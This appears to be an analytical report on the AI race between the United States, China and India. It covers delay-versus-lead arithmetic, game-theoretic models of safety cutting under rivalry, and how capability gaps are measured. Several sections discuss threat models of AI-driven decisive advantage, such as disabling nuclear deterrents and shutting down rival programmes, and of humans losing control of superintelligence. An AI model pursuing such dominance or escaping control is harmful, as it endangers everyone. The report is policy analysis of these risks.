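# The AI race between the United States, China and India, and whether values constraints change it

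## The claim, the three countries and the terms

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Most of the public debate about it includes the argument that if a country imposes values on its AI developers, through safety, fairness or political rules, rivals without such rules will overtake it. American opponents of regulation apply this argument to safety testing and state anti-discrimination laws, while other people apply it to Chinese censorship. The argument is also relevant to India, where the government wants AI to reach farmers and small firms as well as laboratories.

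On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He said "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). President Donald Trump responded the next day in Ireland, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). On 15 September, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that under a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Commentators also argued that a slowdown would help China, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's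 AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Phillips (2026) listed losing ground to China as the main argument against regulation in her newspaper summary of the debate, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*.

Trump had made the argument official in December 2025 in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that to win, American AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He made three complaints about state laws: fifty different sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups; some laws push "ideological bias" into models, and his example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination; and some laws reach beyond the state's own borders. The order contains no estimate of how long any of these laws has delayed anyone.

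People who think values help a country don't give numbers either. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises the opposite argument to Trump's, that stronger rules for the American industry would make the country safer and also slow China, because Chinese advances depend closely on the pace of American ones. The Indian government's press office (PIB) concluded in *Democratising AI in India* (2026) that "scale, inclusion and innovation can progress together". That may be true, but it is also a claim about cause and effect, and it needs the same kind of evidence as Trump's.

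### Four statements in one

The argument owes some of its force to packing several statements into a single sentence. Taken apart, they are:

1. The constraint slows the development of AI in the country that adopts it.
2. The delay is large compared with the gap between that country and its rival.
3. The rival bears no equal constraint of its own.
4. Relative position matters, that is, it makes a real difference how far a country stands ahead of or behind its rival, as distinct from how capable its AI is in absolute terms.

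The argument needs all of these to be true, and any one could be true while the others are false. For example, a rule that delays a country by a week does not threaten a lead of many months, and even a three-month delay does not weaken the country's relative position if its rival's own rules cause a four-month delay.

To judge whether a constraint slows AI development, researchers need to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the constraint. They can't observe this directly, so they have to estimate it, for instance by comparing similar developers under different rules, or the same developer before and after a rule changed. They also have to specify whose development they mean. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come mostly from a few very well-funded firms. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, names Anthropic, Google and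 OpenAI as the largest engines of AI innovation, and puts private American investment in AI above $109 billion for 2024. If fifty sets of state laws do burden start-ups, as Trump wrote, they might well slow diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, without much effect on frontier development.

Estimates of the gap between countries usually come without an estimate of the delay that a rule would cause. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. That warning includes no figure for how much of the lead a given rule would use up. Proposals differ enormously in how much delay they would cause. In the same remarks in which he ruled out a moratorium, Johnson said that the country needs independent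 auditors and more transparency from developers, so he presumably thinks that these would cause little delay. He also said that companies should slow down if they want to. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his remarks, since a voluntary delay reduces the lead as much as a legally required delay of the same length.

American speakers seldom discuss whether China has constraints of its own, and they often describe it as a place without limits. Arguing in 2025 for tighter controls on chip exports, Amodei said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "beholden to an authoritarian government" which would be "far more unfettered" in its abuses if it matched the United States in AI, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. His point concerned what the Chinese state would do with the technology. Even if that state places few limits on itself, it may tightly restrict the companies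 building the technology.

Many of the Americans in this dispute agree that it matters to be ahead of China. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that both American camps wanted to contain China and keep American technological dominance. The experts had their own reasons for putting it that way, but there is some support for their observation, since Amodei wants a slower pace and had also argued for export controls. Disagreement about whether a lead matters comes from outside the two camps. Axios described the contest as having "no clear prize or finish line". The arguments for and against caring about a lead need their own section.

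### The arithmetic of delay and lead

A lead is the time, usually in months, between one country reaching a level of capability and another reaching it. For the follower the same interval is a lag. The effect of constraints on it is a matter of addition and subtraction:

new lead = old lead − delay to the leader + delay to the follower

In an invented example, the leader is 8 months ahead, and constraints delay it by 1 month and the follower by 2 months. The lead becomes 8 − 1 + 2 = 9 months, so it grows even though the leader has slowed itself down. The change in the lead depends on the difference between the two delays, as a few more invented cases show.

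| Delay to the leader | Delay to the follower | Lead afterwards (8 months before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |
| 1 month | none | 7 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 12 months | none | the follower is 4 months ahead |

The common argument is right about the bottom row. If the American lead is close to the six to nine months that Sacks gave, American companies would lose it by pausing for "an extra year or two", unless Chinese companies paused too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had publicly agreed with Amodei, and Phillips reported him as saying that the companies would need their government's help with "international coordination".

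So far every delay has been a fixed amount of time. Suppose a regulator holds each finished model for a month while the developer works on the next one. Every release then comes a month late, and the delay is still one month after ten years. A requirement that permanently takes up part of a developer's effort slows its progress, so the loss accumulates. A developer slowed by 5% loses 1.2 months of progress over 24 months and 2.4 months over 48. If the follower progressed at full speed throughout, a leader slowed by 5% would lose its 8-month lead in 160 months, or a little over thirteen years. A leader slowed by 20% would lose it in 40 months.

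How dangerous a constraint looks therefore depends on how long one expects the contest to last. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper with two scenarios for AI leadership in 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the paper for assuming, without foundation, that the actions that decide the competition will all happen within about two years. If Anthropic is right about that, a 5% drag causes a delay of little more than a month in that time, and only long pauses or long reviews could change the result. Over several decades, small permanent drags would do more harm than a single pause.

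The formula assumes that the two countries progress independently and at a steady pace, and both assumptions may be wrong. A follower that learns from the leader's models and publications will slow down when the leader does, which is the mechanism behind the claim in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. If half of a 4-month delay to the leader passes on to the follower, the 8-month lead shrinks to 6 months, rather than the 4 given by the simple sum. Segal also raises the possibility that developers will use advanced models to build better ones, which could quickly widen the gap between leaders and followers. A month lost early might then reduce the lead by much more than a month later on, which would strengthen the common argument. The size of this effect is unknown, so the sums here should serve only to check whether a claim is of the right order of magnitude.

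### What counts as a values constraint

In this report, a values constraint is a rule or commitment that a government or company adopts for moral, political or social reasons, and that limits or directs how people build, release or use AI. The term covers American safety testing, Chinese censorship and voluntary promises by companies, whether or not the values behind them are good. It excludes export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, because the American ones serve mainly to hold China back. That makes them a competing explanation for the gap between the two countries.

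The reader needs four technical terms to see where a constraint takes effect. Compute is the processing power developers need to build and run a model, and it comes mostly from large banks of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous amount of text and other data well. Weights are those numbers after training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. Post-training is a later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to say.

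Later sections examine six kinds of constraint. Content rules govern what a model may say, and developers meet them mostly through post-training and the choice of data. IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law* covers China's law on labelling AI-generated material. The United States also has content rules. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to stop federal agencies from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Five months later he objected to Colorado's law because, he said, it put ideology into models. So his administration accepts some rules about the political content of AI and rejects others.

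Approval rules require tests or permission before release. China has a system of security assessment and filing. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government early access to certain frontier models, and it explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence. The two countries clearly differ on paper, but how many months this difference delays releases is a separate question.

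Rules and preferences about talent determine who may study, enter the country, or work on the research. Choices about open release determine whether a developer publishes a model's weights so that others can run and modify it. An inclusion mandate directs resources towards people and regions that the market would serve late or not at all, as when a government subsidises compute for small firms or pays for services in minority languages. Limits on military use restrict what armed forces may do with a model. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over such limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Segal recounts that the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. Because limits on military use take effect after a model exists, they could change what a country's army can do without changing how capable its AI is.

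All three countries have values constraints, but they differ over which ones. India's include data protection as well as inclusion, and a 2023 act sets compliance requirements for everyone who handles personal data. Even Executive Order 14365, which demands freedom from cumbersome regulation, calls for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship and respects copyright.

### Three official aims

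American officials openly describe their aim in AI as dominance. The government's *AI Action Plan* describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. In Executive Order 14365, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" that dominance with the lightest possible regulation. This is a pure example of race framing, which describes national AI development as a contest that one country wins and the others lose.

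China's government puts more weight on using AI. The State Council (2025), the country's executive, set out an "AI+" programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It also promotes open-source AI and calls for better ethics codes and security reviews, without suggesting that these conflict with the targets. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese industry's interest in "other axes of progress" partly to this policy and partly to the constraints the industry works under.

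India's stated aim is wide access to AI. PIB places "democratisation at the core" of the national strategy, meaning affordable compute, data and models for start-ups, researchers and public bodies across the country. Segal counts India among the middle powers that hope diffusion will matter at least as much as invention.

These official descriptions are somewhat too neat. According to USSC's *Intelligent everything*, China's 2017 development plan aimed to make the country a global AI leader by 2030, so Beijing has been thinking about its rank for some time. The Indian government's slogan is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India", and PIB presents the mission behind it as a step towards making India a global leader too. All three governments care about relative position, but they would not all measure it the same way. A rule that delayed every American frontier model by a month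 would directly set back the American aim, while a similar delay in China might have very little effect on how many factories and offices use AI by 2027.

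## Why a country's position relative to its rivals is said to matter

If a rule delays a country's AI by three months, the country loses whatever good that AI would have done in that time. Politicians who fear a larger loss, because a rival will use the delay to get ahead, need a reason to think rank matters. They usually give one of four reasons: a lead in AI might grow until nobody can close it; an army's strength depends on its opponent's; the leading country sets standards and wins markets; or the leading country's values spread abroad with its products. Politicians tend not to separate these reasons in speeches, but the reasons concern different kinds of lead, and some have much better support than others.

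### Whether a small lead can become permanent

The boldest argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning of people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others. In their view, AI systems first become able to do most AI research themselves. Better AI then speeds up further research, so the country with the best systems improves them fastest and any gap in capability widens. The leader next uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defences that can defeat a nuclear strike. Finally, it uses force or threats to shut down every other country's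 AI programme, which makes its lead permanent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Amodei has likewise written that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage.

Faster progress would widen the leader's advantage in capability, but would not by itself lengthen its lead in time. Suppose capability doubles every year and the leader is six months ahead, so its AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability later doubled every month in both countries, the same six-month lead would make the leader's AI 64 times as capable. The follower would still reach the same level six months later unless something prevented it. The argument therefore depends heavily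 on its last step, in which the leader uses those six months to stop the follower or to secure something the follower can't copy, such as most of the world's advanced chips.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that leads in AI last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes governments giving up safety oversight for speed, and argues that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. People who expect a lasting lead cite the enormous cost of data centres, American export controls, and the difficulty and expense of switching AI suppliers. Abiri replies that the gap shrank even though the United States had these advantages, including about ten times China's AI computing capacity. On a ranking based on users' votes between chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to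 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computation (the price of running a model fell 280-fold in about two years), open publication, and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

Those figures come from a period when humans still did most AI research, so the convergence of 2024 is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, which was Aschenbrenner's subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and a leading critic of race framing, accepts in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues that such a change of phase is plausible. Abiri also allows that even a one-year lead might justify the sacrifice if a country could do something decisive with it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far and how fast AI will speed up AI research, and experts are split. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, reports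 growing scepticism about a sudden takeoff even among optimistic researchers. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that even a very intelligent system would need data and time-consuming physical experiments to discover anything new. By contrast, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the feedback loop has arguably begun, since AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI.

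### Military strength

Military power is relative. What an army can deter or defeat depends on what the other side has, so a country can become weaker without losing any weapons. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, Amodei has also used this argument, citing the danger of authoritarian governments achieving military dominance through AI as a reason to accelerate American leadership. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

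However, if a country can still destroy its attacker with nuclear weapons after a first strike, a lead in AI gives the attacker much less of an advantage than steel and horses gave the Spanish. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent. Rendall and colleagues, who report his view, are less sure. They think humans trying to predict what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

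Rendall and colleagues themselves object that pursuing a lead can make both sides less safe, whoever is ahead. Because nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, two governments might each enter a crisis believing they would win. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely while superintelligence remains theoretical, but more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Competition may also push governments to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines.

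Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States get so far ahead that China can see it will lose, and then offer a deal in which China accepts limits on dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. This assumes that China would wait quietly while its position got worse. The United States made a comparable offer in 1946, when it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to work reviewed by Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*.

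Military strength is still relative, but a government can't assume that a longer lead makes its country more secure. A lead in general-purpose models also changes the military balance only after the armed forces adopt those models, and limits on military use affect that adoption.

### Standards, markets and diffusion

The AI Action Plan predicts that the leader in AI will set the world's standards, and there is historical support for this. Drexel recounts how Britain led the industrial revolution, and how its steam engines and mechanised looms enabled British law, language and institutions to spread around the world. A country that is first with an important technology can sell it before anyone else does. Its customers then build their own systems around it, which makes it expensive to change supplier later.

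Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the usual reading of that history, in which a country rises by dominating invention in a few new industries and collecting the profits while they are young. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that almost every industry can use the most important technologies, such as electricity and computing, so the benefits take decades to arrive and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely through its economy. That requires large numbers of ordinarily skilled engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in much of chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain, helped by its wide adoption of machine tools and its broad training of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips,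 and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it did not because the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy.

If Ding is right, relative position still matters, but people are watching which country has the most advanced models when they should be watching which uses AI most widely. Delaying a frontier model by a month would then do little harm, while a rule that made hospitals and small manufacturers afraid to use AI might do a lot. Graylin made a similar point about benchmark tests to the Council on Foreign Relations. The leading model on these tests changes every week or two, and he considers holding first place for that long almost meaningless.

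The best reply to Ding is that AI capable of doing a skilled worker's whole job might spread much faster than the technologies he studied, which took decades because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. If Aschenbrenner is right about self-improvement, the contest could be over before slow diffusion mattered. Ding's theory is therefore most convincing if AI resembles earlier technologies.

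Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow, told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that China's best models trailed America's by several months or more. Yet on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, downloads of Chinese models had overtaken downloads of American ones. The American companies were making far more money, since they mostly sell access to closed models, while the Chinese companies gave many of theirs away as open weights. Standards could plausibly follow either America's lead in revenue or China's lead in downloads.

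### Values inside exported systems

Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, said that China would program AI with Chinese values, and that Americans had to "make sure that American values are the values of the world". Drexel quotes her as an example of the belief that technology carries the ethics of its makers. That belief is quite plausible for AI, because developers can train preferences into a model directly. Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values". A ministry, school or newspaper abroad that adopts a Chinese model might get some of those values with it.

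Drexel's own historical example is evidence that a technical lead alone does not spread values. American engineers designed the internet with decentralised control and open protocols, but China turned its part of it into a tool for censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. Drexel concludes that the United States needs to work out deliberately what democratic AI should do, and have the will to spread it. Otherwise, cheap authoritarian systems could outsell slightly better American ones.

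Users can also change a system after they receive it. Graylin mentions about 200,000 variants of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Someone who retrains a model for a new purpose may remove some of its original values, or may not notice them. Drexel's essay does not settle the empirical question of how much political content survives retraining.

If the purpose of leading in AI is to spread a country's values, a country that drops those values to get ahead gives up its reason for leading. A government that holds this view therefore can't treat values constraints purely as a disadvantage. Not every constraint is worthwhile, however, because a model can't spread values if nobody uses it.

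### A model of what rivalry does to safety

Suppose that being first really does matter a great deal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model to find out how the competitors would then behave. It works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
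3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Precautions therefore cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

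Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each has an expected value of 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety to 0.9 wins about 60% of the time, which raises its expected value to 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive. The only equilibrium is a safety level of 0.5 for both, where there is an even chance of disaster and each team expects 0.25, half of what it would expect if both had chosen complete safety.

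The general formula comes from balancing the gain from a small cut in safety against the loss. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this affects the team's decision only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity of only 0.5, *s* is exactly 1, so neither team cuts safety and there is no risk of disaster.

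Information changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. When everyone's capability is public, the leader watches the gap between itself and the second team, and chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by *e*. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to undercut it. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader who is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk. Averaging over all the possible capabilities, with µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

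| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages depend on invented inputs and don't measure the real probability of a disaster, so the pattern is more useful. More enmity raises the risk throughout the table. So do more teams, although with private information and a larger µ, extra teams can reduce it. Ignorance is always the safest condition, which suggests that publishing comparisons of national AI capabilities could increase the risk. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because skill counts for more and skimping gains less. If µ rises to 2 in the first row, the three risks fall to 0%, 33% and 42%.

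In all three information cases, the most capable team wins. Each team cuts its precautions in response to the others, but the cuts cancel out, so the teams finish in the same order as they would if all of them took full precautions. Similarly, equal delays to two countries leave the lead between them unchanged. But a team that held back alone would be more likely to lose, which is the objection people raise to constraints that bind only their own country.

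The model assumes that safety rules slow developers down, so it can't be used to test whether they do. It has a single winner and a single prize, which fits Aschenbrenner's account much better than Ding's. It also doesn't cover enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear something close to this. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and say officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

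Aschenbrenner made a different argument for leading, writing that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending the spare months on safety. The public-information case gives this some support, since a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. Hatz's review also cites later work that finds closely matched competitors particularly dangerous.

A country that sprints to build a bigger lead may use up the time it hoped to gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most capable AI it has built, and a safety range, meaning the most capable AI it could handle safely. Safety research extends the range, and the developer has to hold back when the frontier is about to pass it. Racing makes it harder to hold back. It also shortens the time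 the world spends at each level of capability, which leaves less time for safety research using AI of that level. The problem is smaller if the lead comes from slowing the follower down, for instance with export controls.

Real people do not behave quite like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a game in which they repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step. Unsafe development moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more, but raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be, and players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

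In further analysis that they had not planned in advance, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and this result was robust. The finding in the title is less robust. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead made an Unsafe choice less likely, but this effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when first-round choices were excluded (p = 0.113). The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could affect everyone. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that competitors copy each other's recklessness.

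### Whether talk of a race creates one

If rivals respond to each other in this way, believing in a race could help start one. Critics of race framing say this is happening, and that the belief began with people who profit from it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the same story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It draws on its author's research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others.

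The AI Now Institute says the story of an AI race benefits American AI companies. It brings them government support, makes them look too strategically important to fail, and lets them describe calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest. Industry-backed campaigners used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, it has helped to justify subsidies and direct investment.

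This is good evidence of a motive, but a profitable claim can still be true. The story also doesn't suit every company. It helped justify export controls that closed a huge market to Nvidia and made both Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy, as AI Now acknowledges. Whether the story is accurate depends on what China is doing.

Scholars use the term "arms race" more carefully than politicians do. Of the 43 works Hatz reviewed, those that discuss the point tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. The competition could still include an arms race in military applications.

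Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They think students of international relations have neglected the last danger. They argue that a race would divert time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on problems both countries need to solve. Because no government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, they recommend that countries share safety methods even with competitors, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

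They also warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Semiconductors offer a partial precedent. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan dates the acceleration to two waves of American controls, one under the first Trump administration and another in 2022 and 2023. Chinese officials then made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. They were reacting to measures that hurt them, not just to speeches, so this only indirectly supports the claim that framing alone creates a race.

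### Whether China is seeking superintelligence

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence, in order to dominate the world, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They also see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the United States has not consistently acted like a country in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

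Chan's testimony to Congress supports this for the Chinese government. He said that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who care more about spreading AI through the economy, as in the AI+ programme. Graylin thinks perhaps one or two Chinese laboratories share the Silicon Valley view of AGI, and that officials took no interest in DeepSeek until its models became famous.

There is also serious evidence of China's ambition in AI, some of it from the same sources. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amadori and colleagues. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Chan compares China's national effort on chips to the Manhattan Project, and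 the country's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Even Abiri, who opposes framing AI as a race, describes a Chinese government that keeps its oversight flexible so that the country can compete for a leading position in AI.

These facts are consistent if being a leading AI power and building superintelligence first are treated as separate goals. There is strong evidence that China's government has the first goal. There is evidence that some companies have the second, but very little that the state does. Public documents would not reveal a secret programme, and spending is an unclear guide to China's aims. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, many times Alibaba's budget, but Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips and capital, so their spending reflects those limits at least as much as their goals.

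If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, an American delay at the frontier is less dangerous than Aschenbrenner's argument implies, because China would not be trying to exploit the delay. Beijing's priorities could change, however. Chinese leaders sped up their chip programme considerably once they decided that dependence on foreign suppliers was a threat, and they might speed up work on AGI if they came to believe it would decide the balance of power.

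## How the gap between national AI capabilities is measured

Estimates from 2026 of the AI gap between the United States and China differ widely. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. But a week after the announcement, British and American government testers found K3 "significantly below" the best American models at hacking.

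Both verdicts could be right, since a model may be good at designing web pages and bad at hacking. But some of the disagreement comes from arithmetic errors, including one in the year's most quoted figure.

### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". Its evidence comes from Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was 39 points lower, at 1,464.

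The standard Elo formula converts a difference of *d* points into the higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point lead on Arena means that people comparing the two models would prefer the American one 55.6% of the time. The figure would be 50% for two equal models, so it is reasonable to summarize Arena's finding as a small difference.

The 2.7% figure comes from dividing the 39-point gap by a rating of 1,464. This percentage isn't meaningful because Elo ratings have no natural zero, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would rise to 8.4%. The percentage also depends on which model's rating is used as the divisor. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI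 gives a 49-point gap between closed and open-weight models as both 3.3% and 3.4%, apparently because it divided by the higher rating for the first figure and the lower one for the second.

Journalists then compared the 2.7% with figures in other units. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, while the 2.7% is a percentage of an Elo rating. The gap did narrow after 2023, but this comparison can't show by how much.

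Published figures for the past Arena gap also differ. For February 2025, Abiri gave 1.7%, while the 2026 AI Index gives 0.4%. The newer edition uses ratings that correct for the style of answers, which might explain the difference. The Index also says that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. One passage says DeepSeek's R1 model briefly passed the best American systems on Arena in February 2025, but another puts it five points behind. State of AI, an annual review of the industry, found that no Chinese model had taken first place on Arena and held it.

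Stanford's ratings allow an estimate of the gap in months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 39-point gap is roughly five months of progress. This is a rough estimate, because ratings jump whenever a company releases a new model. By this estimate, though, the gap that Stanford HAI describes as closed is about as long as some that other researchers describe as substantial.

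Arena is also an imperfect measure of capability because it records what people like, and voters can judge tone and layout far more easily than the correctness of a long proof. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the site, since companies can test different versions of a model there without publishing the results.

### Ability minus difficulty

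The US government measures the gap through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. (By November 2026, NIST was writing the name as CAISSI, as in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).) CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams, where examiners want to compare pupils who have sat papers of different difficulty. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions:

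probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the difficulty of the task. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. To get from this formula to a lag in months, CAISI does the following:

1. It runs many models on the same tasks and records which ones succeed.
2. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the results together. Each of five subjects (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) has equal weight.
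3. It plots every model's ability against its release date and fits a trend line for each country's best models.
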